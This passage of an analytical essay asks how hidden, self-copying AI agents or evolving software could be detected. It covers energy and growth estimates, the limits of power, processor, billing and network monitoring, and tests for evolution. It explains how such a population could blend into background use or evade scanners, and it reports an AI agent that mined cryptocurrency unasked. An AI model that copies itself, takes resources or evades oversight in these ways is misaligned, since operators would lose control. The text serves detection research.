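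Software resembles Kolchinsky's second case. When a computer deletes a program, it marks the space as free, and another program later overwrites that space. This does not reverse the copying process, so the deletion rate is not δ, and England's rule gives no minimum for a worm or an AI agent. The dispute does not affect detection, because even under the rule, a program that copied itself daily and reverted once in a billion years would have to release only about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per copy.

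Detection depends instead on how much computing, storage and traffic a program uses in practice. A program that keeps a 10-watt device busy for a day uses 864,000 joules, about eight million billion times the Landauer minimum for its 4.5 gigabytes. Sending those gigabytes to another machine takes six minutes at 100 megabits per second. A copy that sits on a disk without running uses almost no electricity, but it still takes up disk space.

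### Ten megawatts in a world total

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. A million hidden copies using 10 watts each would need 10 megawatts, or about 0.02% of that average.

Nobody would notice an extra 10 megawatts in the world figure for data centres' electricity use. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports an estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that this use rose by 17% in 2025. At that rate, average demand grows by about 22 megawatts a day, so ordinary business adds 10 megawatts every eleven hours.

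The world figure is also an estimate, not a sum of meter readings. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, the IEA bases its projections for this secretive industry on shipments of AI servers and uses satellite images to follow the construction of 93 large AI sites. A process running on servers that have already been bought would not affect the shipments or the construction.

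Whether a local electricity meter would reveal the process depends more on how concentrated the process is than on how large it is. If all 10 megawatts went to one data centre that normally uses 40, its consumption would rise by a quarter and the operator would want to know which customer was responsible. But if the million copies were in a million homes, each would use only as much electricity as one LED bulb left on all year, about 88 kilowatt-hours.

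The data-centre boom fits Blackmore's scenario and ordinary commercial demand equally well, so it cannot favour either explanation. She predicted enormous demand, with people building ever bigger machines while the evolution inside them goes on beyond their understanding. According to the IEA, investment in data centres reached $565 billion in 2025, and the stock of servers for AI work has grown 18-fold since 2020. That growth is consistent with her prediction, but companies ordered those servers for work they wanted done. Better evidence would be a persistent gap between the electricity that data centres use and the work that their customers and operators can account for.

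### A copy that doubles every day

Steady use can blend into the background, but exponential growth soon outruns it. Take a single 10-watt copy whose descendants double in number every day, roughly the pace that Anthropic projected for AI agents on household devices. One per cent of 55 gigawatts is 550 megawatts, enough for 55 million copies, and the time to reach it is:

log₂(55,000,000) ≈ 25.7 days

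| Day | Copies | Power | Share of average data-centre use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 watts | Negligible |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 kilowatts | 0.00002% |
| 20 | 1 million | 10 megawatts | 0.02% |
| 26 | 67 million | 670 megawatts | 1.2% |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 11 gigawatts | 19% |

The population takes 20 days to reach the size of the hidden process described above, and less than six more to reach 1% of the total. Anyone who relied on a monthly electricity bill would first see the growth when the population accounted for nearly a fifth of world use.

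The first copy's power use hardly affects the date. A population that started with a 100-watt copy would reach 1% only about three days earlier. The doubling time matters much more, because the wait is proportional to it. A population that doubled every 30 days would take a little over two years to reach 1%.

No real population could follow the table to the end. Each copy needs a machine that can run it and that it can get into, and the supply of such machines is limited. Suppose there are K of them and the copies choose their targets at random. When N machines already have a copy, only a fraction 1 − N/K of the attempts can succeed in starting a new one, so the population grows like this:

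N(next day) = N + N(1 − N/K)

While few machines are occupied, the population doubles each day. When half are occupied, it grows by only 50% a day, and growth stops as the remaining machines fill up. With a million machines, growth ends at 10 megawatts, the power used by the hidden process in the last example. In the Toronto experiment, which had 33 machines, growth slowed well before the end of the week.

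Suitable machines may be scarcer than the example assumes. It has one 10-watt device running a whole agent, but Anthropic needed 15 TV boxes to run one model. The stock of computers is also effectively fixed for a process that doubles daily, because new hardware would not arrive in time. The IEA reports shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory and power equipment, as well as delays in connecting data centres to the grid. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that renewable power projects generally take one to five years and transmission lines several times longer.

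People can also slow or stop the growth by deleting copies. If the population doubles each day and defenders then delete a fraction c of it, the daily growth factor is 2(1 − c). Deleting half the copies each day keeps the population constant, and deleting more shrinks it. Deleting 40% a day would not stop the growth, but the population would take about 98 days instead of 26 to reach 1% of world use, which would give people more time to find out what is happening and write better defences.

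A process that has stayed hidden for years is therefore unlikely to be doubling daily. It is more likely to be small, or limited by a shortage of machines, with an R close to 1, though it could still evolve.

### The background it could hide in

Even a local meter is useful only if someone knows what it should read. Much of the world's computing runs without anyone watching it closely, and some runs against the wishes of the machine's owner.

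The hidden process could most easily go unnoticed on servers that nobody claims. An organisation may finish a project, lose track of the machine that ran it and go on paying for the electricity. How much electricity these servers use is hard to infer from public totals. TechRadar puts the world's data-centre capacity at about 120 gigawatts, more than twice the average use in 2025. The difference doesn't measure idle servers, because capacity has grown since 2025, new buildings take time to fill, and operators keep some capacity in reserve for peaks and breakdowns. But if forgotten machines used even 1% of data centres' electricity, that would be 550 megawatts, or 55 times as much as the hidden process.

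Illicit currency mining is a closer model because it consists of hidden computation. Some digital currencies reward people for performing calculations, and criminals can collect the reward while somebody else pays for the electricity. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports finding mining code in 43 applications on websites that host AI models, 42 of them on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. The one on Replicate was presented as a tool for enlarging images. It also contained a mining program, hid it from the list of running processes, and was set up to use powerful graphics processors at the user's expense.

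If each of the 43 applications used a kilowatt around the clock, together they would need 43 kilowatts, less than half a per cent of the 10-megawatt process's power. The search covered only a small part of computing, so it gives no estimate of mining as a whole. But it shows that unwanted programs run on machines built for AI, and that the people who write them try to keep them from being noticed.

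Miners also make any other hidden process harder to recognise. Among 1,000 cases of unexplained processor use, for example, 999 might be mining and one a self-sustaining process of the kind Blackmore described. A test that correctly identified 99% of the miners would still leave investigators with about ten to distinguish from that process.

Background network traffic includes computers fetching updates, making backups and indexing web pages without anyone asking for each transfer, and abandoned worms still scanning for new machines. A 4.5-gigabyte model is about the size of a film, so one transfer a day from a home connection would look ordinary. Sending 100 gigabytes to each new machine would be far more conspicuous, as O'Reilly noted in Futurism about Palisade's tests.

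Traffic from copying also depends on how fast the population is growing. If a million copies doubled in a day, they would send a million model files, or 4.5 petabytes. If the population instead stayed at a million and each copy lasted 100 days, replacing the losses would take only 10,000 transfers a day. Traffic would be 99% lower, but electricity use would be the same.

### Four kinds of record

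People who run computers already keep records, mostly to control costs and stop intruders, and these records might expose an unexpected process. Each kind of record covers a different part of what a self-copying program does.

| Record | What it measures | Where it works best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity used by a building, rack or machine | Heavy, continuous computing in one place | Dormant copies and small loads on many machines |
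| Processor accounts | Computing time used by each program | A new program on a machine with a regular workload | Programs that hide or run inside others |
| Cloud bills | Machines, storage and data transfers that a customer pays for | Extra machines rented through a stolen account | Work on machines that the customer already rents |
| Network traffic | Which machines exchange data, when and how much | Large transfers and contact with unfamiliar machines | Small messages and transfers that look routine |

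**Power measurement** works from outside the computer. A program that has taken control of a machine may be able to falsify the machine's own records, but it can't alter a separate meter on the power supply. The difficulty is separating the program's power use from everything else's. Suppose a server's hourly readings vary at random by about 50 watts. An extra 10 watts would be undetectable in any one reading, but the average of 400 readings would have a standard error of 50/√400, or 2.5 watts, so the extra 10 watts would stand out clearly.

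Those 400 hours are nearly 17 days, long enough for a population that doubles daily to grow from one copy to more than 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the normal workload stays the same, but a software update or a few more customers could easily add 10 watts. Taking more readings reduces random error but does not correct for a changing baseline.

**Processor accounting** is more specific, because the operating system keeps a running total of the processor time each program has used. An administrator can see that an unfamiliar program used six hours of processor time overnight, even if the building's electricity use barely changed. However, this works only if programs are correctly named and the operating system reports their use accurately. *Your Space is My Zone* reports that some miners used the names of common legitimate programs and others hid from the list of running programs.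 If an agent ran inside a legitimate program, the operating system would count the agent's processor time as that program's.

Comparing records of computing use with power readings can help reveal a concealed process. If a processor is recorded as idle for most of the night but draws as much power as a busy one, a process may be running without being recorded. Faulty hardware or a faulty meter could produce the same mismatch, but the machine is worth examining in either case.

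**Cloud billing** can expose unauthorised computing because more people check spending than computing use. A company whose bill jumps from $10,000 to $30,000 will probably investigate, even if it has no security staff. This makes billing a good defence against an agent that rents new machines with stolen credentials. It works badly when the price does not depend on use. If a customer rents a machine at a fixed monthly price, a copy that runs during idle hours adds nothing to the bill. Some of the cryptocurrency miners on AI platforms started running while the platform was still assembling the application, so they used the platform's resources rather than the customer's. A monthly bill can also arrive after a process that doubles daily has already spread widely.

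**Network monitoring** is the only one of the four that records copying between machines directly. A program cannot reach another computer over a network without producing traffic, though it can run for years without sending anything. Many organisations keep flow records, which show which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged, but not the contents. *SoK* (2021), a review of research on mining malware, cites detectors that look for miners in such records.

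Flow records could also help reconstruct a family tree. If machine A sends 4.5 gigabytes to machine B, and B later sends the same amount to C and D, the pattern suggests that the copy on B came from A and the copies on C and D came from B. Counting the branches would give a rough estimate of R. The method would work much less well for text, because a self-spreading message of a few kilobytes could travel inside an ordinary email or a reply from one agent to another.

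This kind of monitoring has already exposed unplanned activity by an AI agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on training its ROME model, describes firewall alerts that the team first took for a conventional security incident. The alerts led the team to an agent that had used processors to mine cryptocurrency without being asked.

Success rates for detecting miners would be a poor guide to how often these methods would catch an evolving population. A typical miner is easier to recognise because it computes almost continuously and stays in contact with a service that assigns work and collects results. An AI agent might compute in bursts and contact many different machines, as legitimate agents do. A detector trained to recognise miners could miss such an agent completely, while one that flags every unusual load would produce so many false alarms that the agent would be hard to find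 among them.

### What a resource trace cannot settle

Some replicators would leave no separate trace in energy or computing use, because they would be copied by computation that people want anyway. A language model uses the same amount of electricity if it writes one phrase in place of another of the same length. A self-spreading message in an agent's notes takes some extra computing because the agent has to read it, but a 100-word message added to 10,000 words of notes would increase the reading by only 1%.

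These are also among the most likely candidates for Blackmore's process, because software already copies enormous amounts of text. Such information would add almost nothing to measured energy use, but anyone could find it by reading the text or testing the models. Her claim that people would know of the process only by its energy use is therefore least accurate in these cases.

Selection could also make a population harder to detect as it evolves. Imagine 100 copies that use 100 watts each and 100 that use 10 watts. The heavy users would leave 1.2 new copies each if nobody interfered, and the light users 1.1. But people look for high electricity use, and they remove 20% of the heavy users and 5% of the light ones before they can copy themselves. The reproduction numbers become 0.96 and 1.045:

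| | At the start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 44 |
| Light users | 100 | 241 |
| All copies | 200 | 285 |
| Total power | 11.0 kilowatts | 6.8 kilowatts |

The population grows by 43% while its electricity use falls by 38%. Someone who monitored only electricity use would conclude that the problem was going away. Ofria's programs in Avida evolved to evade his test in much the same way.

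Selection does not always favour variants that use less computing. Without the removals, the heavy users in this example would outcompete the others, and the trace would grow as Blackmore expected. An agent that runs a large model can also reduce its computing only so far, because every answer takes a certain amount of calculation. Whether computing use rises or falls depends on whether extra computing gains a variant more copies than detection removes.

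Even a large, unmistakable increase in energy or computing use would not identify its cause. A faulty program that starts two new copies of itself whenever it crashes will double its processor use at regular intervals until the machine stops. Use also rises when a thief installs cryptocurrency miners on more machines every day, or when a worm spreads by making only identical copies of itself and therefore cannot evolve.

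Evolution can also occur without any change in total power use. If a million copies fill all the machines available to them and each uses 10 watts, they use 10 megawatts in total, even as a new variant rises from 50% of the population to 70%. To detect that change, an investigator would have to collect copies at different times and compare their contents.

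## How to tell evolution from mere copying

Suppose that investigators have found the same unfamiliar program on several thousand machines and have saved copies of it from different dates. They know that it multiplies. To find out whether it also evolves, they could run five tests, in this order:

1. Reconstruct the family tree of the copies.
2. Check that copies inherit changes.
3. Check that variants leave different numbers of copies because of those changes.
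4. Rule out drift.
5. Rule out a person who edits the copies or chooses among them.

A population that passes the first four tests is evolving. The last one settles whether it does so without human intervention in Blackmore's sense.

### The family tree

To build a family tree, investigators look for changes that some copies share. Suppose the oldest copies have none of three changes, X, Y and Z. Some later copies have X, others have X and Y, and a few have all three. The simplest explanation is a line of descent that gained X, then Y, then Z. If some copies had Y but not X, either errors changed the same place twice or two lines merged, as macro viruses did. A second random error in the same place is unlikely in a 100-kilobyte program, which has 800,000 bits, so a merger is the better guess.

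This reasoning is weaker for agents that rewrite their own code, because two agents running on the same language model might write the same repair independently. A shared quirk that serves no purpose is better evidence of descent than a shared repair, as with the nonsense phrase in the training data.

If every copy came straight from one download server, the tree of descent is a star and contains no lineages that could evolve.

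Investigators often couldn't build a tree from the copies themselves, because too few would differ. At the error rate from the Globus transfers, only one copy in 12.6 million of a 100-kilobyte program contains an error, so several thousand copies would probably be identical. Investigators might still be able to tell from network flow records which machine infected which. For AI agents, Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of prompts, memory, tools, model merges and adapters (small add-on sets of weights). Investigators could read the tree directly from such records, but only for systems whose developers cooperate.

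### Inherited changes that affect copying

Investigators can test heredity by putting copies with and without a change on an isolated network, letting them multiply for several generations, and comparing their descendants. The inheritance can be imperfect.

Investigators can use the same network to test whether the change affects copying. Variants from the wild may differ in several ways, and the change under study may have no effect itself but occur alongside one that does, like the harmless file name in the three-attempt program. This problem is easier to avoid with software than with organisms, because investigators can make two versions that differ only in the change being tested. They still need many copies. If the true averages are 1.2 and 1.0 new copies made per copy, and the numbers vary at random from one copy to the next, testing 500 copies of each version would give a difference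 about three times its standard error.

The laboratory also has to reproduce the conditions that gave a variant its advantage outside. The corrupted variant of the CIH virus probably had an advantage because scanners did not recognise it, so on a network without scanners it would look no better than the original.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts:

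Δ⟨z⟩ = Cov(w, z)/⟨w⟩ + ⟨w · δ⟩/⟨w⟩

Here z is a parent's value of the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and δ is the average change in the trait from the parent to its copies. Angle brackets mean an average over all parents. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The first term therefore measures selection, and the second measures transmission, the changes between parent and offspring. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) applies an equation of this form to AI lineages to track how common a class of failures becomes.

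Suppose two equally common variants leave 1.2 and 1.0 copies per generation, so average w is 1.1. If z is 1 for the first variant and 0 for the second, ⟨z⟩ is the first variant's share, and the covariance of w and z is 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If every copy inherits its parent's variant, δ is zero and the first variant's share rises by 0.05/1.1, or 4.5 percentage points, to 54.5%. After ten generations, the first variant outnumbers the second by 1.2¹⁰ to 1, or about 6.2 to 1, and its share is 86%.

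If 5% of the first variant's copies revert to the second, the transmission term is −2.7 points, so the first variant's share rises only to 51.8% in the first generation and eventually levels off at 70%. If more than one copy in six reverted, the first variant would die out despite its advantage.

The two terms also separate selection (the first) from learning (the second). In the Darwinian case that Lo and Zhao modelled, all the improvement comes from selection. The notes that Anthropic's agents left for their successors probably improved mostly through learning.

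The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever causes the differences in w. A lucky variant, a harmless trait that accompanies a useful one, and a trait that a breeder likes all produce a positive covariance. *Evolutionary AI Control* deals with luck by using each parent's expected number of offspring, much as Okasha proposed, but it allows a developer's reward or benchmark score to influence that number. Investigators who find a positive selection term still have to look for its cause.

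### Drift and neutral shadows

Suppose limited storage keeps a population at 200, and two variants copy equally well. A variant that starts at 50% will typically have drifted by about 11 percentage points after ten generations. The rise from 50% to 86% is more than three times as large, so luck would be a poor explanation for it. In a population of 20, the typical drift is about 32 points, so the same rise would be weak evidence of selection.

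Repeated results are better evidence of selection than a single large one. If investigators start ten isolated networks with equal numbers of two variants, a variant with no advantage has an even chance of becoming more common in each, and will do so in all ten about once in 1,024 attempts.

For populations with many variants, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed statistics of "evolutionary activity". *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* explains how a later version works. Researchers run a "neutral shadow", a model identical to the real one except that they have turned natural selection off. In practice, whenever the real population makes a copy, the shadow can make one from a randomly chosen parent. A variant's activity is the excess of its real numbers over what the shadow leads one to expect, added up over its lifetime:

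activity of variant i = Σₜ [nᵢ(t) − sᵢ(t)]

nᵢ(t) is the number of copies of variant i at time t, and sᵢ(t) is the number expected without selection. In the population of 200, the better variant rises from 100 copies to about 172, whereas without selection it would stay at 100 on average. The excess adds up to about 440 over ten generations. Chance alone would typically produce a total of about 140 above or below zero.

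Bedau averaged this activity over all variants, counted the activity of new variants separately, and sorted systems into four classes. Systems in the lowest class have bounded diversity and no activity above the neutral level. None of the artificial-life models he tested, including Tierra, reached the highest class. He speculated that internet traffic might belong in that class, partly because it had grown strongly for so long. This growth is weak evidence, because traffic also grows when people watch more films, and nobody can rerun the internet without selection for comparison.

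The shadow must also be realistic. A copy that lands on a well-connected server may leave hundreds of offspring whatever its traits, so luck matters more than in the calculation above. One remedy is to keep the observed tree of which machine infected which, place the changes on it at random many times, and count how often a neutral change spreads as well as the real one.

Without a neutral model for comparison, uneven numbers of variants are little evidence of selection, because some variants become common and others stay rare even when none has an advantage. *Critical and Near-Critical Branching Processes* predicts the abundances of variants in a neutral model and in sanda, a closed computer world whose programs differ in copying speed. These differences made the prediction much harder, so the two cases are not easy to tell apart by eye.

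### People who edit or choose

A new version released by a person will often appear on a machine that held no older copy, and will contain many changes at once. Login records may show who put it there, and bursts of change during one country's working hours would also suggest a human editor. The style of the code is not a reliable sign of whether a person made the changes, now that both people and agents write code with language models.

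The most direct test is to seal part of the population in an isolated network, without human intervention. If new variants keep appearing there and replacing old ones, the process can continue without a human to edit the program or select variants. If change stops, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may be too small or the program may depend on something it used to find online, as the Toronto worm depended on published security advice.

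Three kinds of software could easily pass for evolving populations (an edited fork is a version that someone copies from an existing program and develops separately):

| | Self-scrambling virus | Edited fork | Successive AI model releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from copy to copy | Yes, though scrambling obscures it | Yes | Loose: developers may reuse designs and data but train new weights |
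| Inherited changes | No, each copy gets a new appearance | Yes | Some |
| Effect of changes on later copies | None that lasts | Often large | Often large |
| Human role | People wrote the scrambling code | People make the changes and choose versions | People make the changes and choose models |

The Price equation shows why scrambling a virus's appearance doesn't make the next generation better at hiding. Suppose a scanner misses half of the virus's copies because of their appearance, and these leave an average of 1.2 offspring each while the others leave 1.0. Selection raises the hidden copies' share by 4.5 percentage points. If the scrambling code then gives the hidden appearance to half of all offspring, transmission lowers that share by the same 4.5 points, returning it to half.

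Model releases are harder to classify. Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence between humans and AI treats a model family as a lineage and a training and deployment cycle of three months to a year as a generation. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also counts whole trained models as replicators, provided that each lineage keeps a fixed way of representing its input and its success depends on its performance. In a simulation with very small language models, selection between lineages weakly but persistently favoured lower error.

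According to that paper, the comparison fails when engineers change what the models are selected for instead of only speeding up the search. Developers often do this between releases, so for now the releases are a case of breeding. As AI systems come closer to designing their own successors, as in Harris's model, investigators would have to separate the systems' influence from the engineers' more carefully.

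### Abundance patterns

The tests so far require investigators to recognise the copies and read the changes. Astrobiologists have a harder problem because they don't know what alien life would be made of. Some of their methods might also work on an unknown digital process.

Dorn, Nealson and Adami (2011), in *Monomer Abundance Distribution Patterns as a Universal Biosignature*, proposed detecting life by the proportions of simple building blocks. Chemistry without life produces mostly the smallest amino acids, glycine and alanine. Living things use energy to make heavier ones they need, and these are much more abundant in 125 measurements from soils, sediments and water than in laboratory syntheses without life.

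They then looked for the same effect in Avida, where the building blocks are computer instructions. Mutations inserted each of the 29 instructions with equal probability, so without selection each would eventually make up about 3.4% of the code. The team evolved 350 populations from two very different ancestors, at seven mutation rates. Nearly all developed a distinctive mix of instructions that resembled neither equal proportions nor the ancestor's mix. NAND, used in calculations that earned extra processor time, became common, while JUMP-F, which often prevents reproduction when a mutation inserts it, became rare.

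A sceptic could object that the pattern depended on the equal supply of instructions. Dorn and Adami (2011), in *Robust Monomer-Distribution Biosignatures in Evolving Digital Biota*, therefore changed the odds of inserting each instruction in 18 different ways, with 25 populations for each. They measured selection bias as:

SBᵢ = Σₙ (Cᵢₙ − μᵢₙ)

Cᵢₙ is instruction i's share of the code in population n, and μᵢₙ is its share of the mutations there. Dividing the sum by the 450 populations gives the average excess. They also measured how strongly an instruction's final share depended on its supply. A slope of 1 means the share rises by as much as the supply does, and a slope of 0 means supply makes no difference.

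| Instruction | Selection bias | Average excess, in percentage points | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUT (outputs a result) | 31.1 | +6.9 | 0.83 |
| NAND (does logic) | 20.7 | +4.6 | 1.24 |
| DIVIDE (splits off an offspring) | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0.18 |
| JUMP-F (skips forward) | −11.1 | −2.5 | 0.28 |

DIVIDE shows why one number is not enough. Its bias is close to zero, yet no program can reproduce without it. A second DIVIDE is nearly always fatal, so programs keep almost exactly one however often mutation supplies more, and only the low slope reveals the selection. All 28 instructions in the analysis differed significantly from the neutral expectation. (The team left out the 29th because the simulator itself uses it to fill empty memory.)

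Copying alone can produce an unusual pattern. When Dorn and colleagues introduced self-copiers into a world of random code, the ancestor's mix of instructions spread first, and an adapted mix later replaced it. A worm that made only perfect copies would spread its ancestor's mix but never produce the adapted one. Descendants of two different ancestors also grew more alike, which is better evidence of selection.

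The method also needs a reliable baseline. Dorn and Adami warn that a natural process nobody had considered could produce a false positive, that decay can erase a real signature, and that a small population may not stand out from its surroundings. A baseline is especially hard to establish on ordinary disks, because programmers and compilers also favour some instructions over others. An investigator who compared ordinary software with random bytes would mistake these preferences for selection. And since people chose the tasks that Avida rewarded, the signature cannot show that selection is free of human influence.

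### Assembly index and copy number

Assembly theory proposes a more general signature. In *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023) define an object's assembly index as the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, if anything already built can be reused. The string ABABABAB takes three steps, which make AB, then ABAB, then the whole string. ABCDEFGH takes seven because nothing in it repeats.

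A complicated object might be a fluke if only one exists, but many identical ones suggest a process that makes them reliably. The theory therefore combines the index aᵢ with the number of copies nᵢ:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) · (nᵢ − 1)/N_T

N_T is the total number of objects. In a collection of 100, fifty copies of ABABABAB add about 10 to A, fifty copies of ABCDEFGH add about 537, and an object that appears only once adds nothing.

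Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, derive the highest index that should be detectable without selection:

a_M = ⌊ln(N_T/M)/ln(1 + b)⌋ − 1

M is the smallest number of copies an instrument can register, b is the number of new structures each step could lead to, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For a trillion objects, with M = 1,000 and b = 9, the threshold is 8. A sample a thousand times larger raises it only to 11. The derivation assumes that objects form equally along all possible branches.

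Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, report that experiments have found molecules with an assembly index above 15 only in samples from living things. Hazen and colleagues dispute this threshold in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, where they calculated indices of up to 21 for components of two rare minerals. Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, replied that their own figures were measurements of organic molecules, while Hazen's were theoretical values for inorganic ones. This reply defends the threshold for organic molecules but leaves no general threshold that researchers could apply to software.

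Other critics question whether the index is new. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that the procedure for calculating it is equivalent to a family of file-compression methods and does not explain selection. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) finds no evidence that the index works better than other ways of counting repetition. Kempes and colleagues answer with pairs of objects that have the same index but different compression scores, or the reverse. They also prove that finding the exact index is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it.

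*Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) takes up the same question for strings and notes that one earlier attempt at a proof broke the theory's rules. Investigators would probably have to use approximations, which *Assembly Spaces* (2026) obtains with methods for finding a string's grammar. In practice, a compressor detects repeated code well enough, as high-order entropy did in BFF.

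A more serious problem is that computers make copying so easy. A string of 64 random bytes usually has an assembly index of 63, and one person with a copy command can make a million identical files. The files have both a high index and a high copy number, without any selection among them. Cronin and Walker would not call this result a mistake, because they count technology as a product of life. The result is still useless for Blackmore's purpose, because a person made the copies.

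*On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory* (2022) makes a related objection with a "deceiver" algorithm, a simple procedure that builds objects with a misleadingly high assembly index. Kempes and colleagues have a good reply for the origin of life. A short program can print the first hundred digits of the number e, but before life began there were no computers to run it, so a molecule with that sequence would have had to form step by step. Sharma and colleagues hope to extend the theory to computer programs and memes, but this reply, the theory's best defence against deceivers, does not apply on the internet, where computers already exist.

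### Rana and Singh's five properties

Regulators may want to know whether an AI system could start evolving before it does. For this, Rana and Singh proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" in July 2026. It examines the whole system around a model and looks for five properties:

1. **Replication:** the system can copy itself or create new instances on its own.
2. **Heredity:** prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist from one instance to the next.
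3. **Variation:** the system can rewrite, fine-tune, merge or otherwise modify these.
4. **Selection:** rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market success, survival or evasion favour some versions.
5. **Environmental access:** the system can reach browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or an institution's workflows.

Their central question is "Can this system become a lineage?" The first four properties match the conditions for evolution. The last affects how far a population could spread and how easily people could stop it, but evolution doesn't require it, since Tierra's programs evolved without access to the outside.

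A system could have all five and still die out, because none of them measures R. They also don't separate selection by people from selection by the environment, since the fourth includes both benchmarks and evasion. Rana and Singh set conditions for release, including no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing, no unsupervised self-deployment, signed variants that people can revoke, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. These are clear enough to audit. The letter also calls for measurable thresholds, but it contains no data and does not specify how much heredity or variation would be too much. An assessor could add the missing numbers by measuring R and the share of changes that copies inherit.

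### What would count for and against

The strongest evidence for Blackmore's process would be a dated series of copies from machines with unrelated owners, showing that a change arose after the last human edit and then spread. The changed version would also have to outperform the original on isolated networks more often than it would in a neutral shadow, a model in which copies survive at random. A second useful change in the same line would show that adaptations were accumulating, which never happened in the accidental virus variants.

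Evidence against a particular candidate is easier to get. If all the copies come from one server, if changes disappear in the next generation, or if variants rise and fall no faster than in the shadow (a control run without selection), the candidate is being copied but is not evolving by selection. If its changes persist but no new ones appear while its maintainer is away, it may well be evolving, but with a human making the variants.

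In a discussion on the website of the National Humanities Center (2010), Blackmore suggested that machines might be selecting from stored information that no human had ever seen. If such a process were hidden from people "by definition", as she put it, nobody could obtain evidence that none exists anywhere. But an administrator can open a file that nobody has opened before, so the chance of discovering such a process depends on how many machines people check.

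Suppose the process occupies 10,000 hosts, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing it to someone who recognises it. The chance that none does is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

That is about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. A process this large would almost certainly come to light even though each host was very unlikely to reveal it. The result depends heavily on the hosts being monitored and different from one another:

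| Hosts | Independent chances of exposure | Chance that the process stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, all monitored and all different | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 10,000, with one in ten monitored | 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000, with one in a hundred monitored | 100 | 90% |
| 10,000, all monitored but of only 20 kinds | 20 | 98% |
| 10,000, all monitored and all alike | 1 | 99.9% |

The last two rows assume that hosts of the same kind either all detect the process or all miss it. This could happen if they ran the same software and scanner, because whatever hid the process on one would hide it on the rest. Real machines fall somewhere between this and full independence.

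These figures determine how much the lack of a discovery should change anyone's mind. Someone might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a process on 10,000 hosts exists. If the first row applies, the lack of a discovery should lower that probability to about one in 22,000. If only one host in a hundred is monitored, it should lower it only to about 48%. Size matters just as much, since a process on 50 well-monitored and varied hosts would still have a 95% chance of escaping notice.
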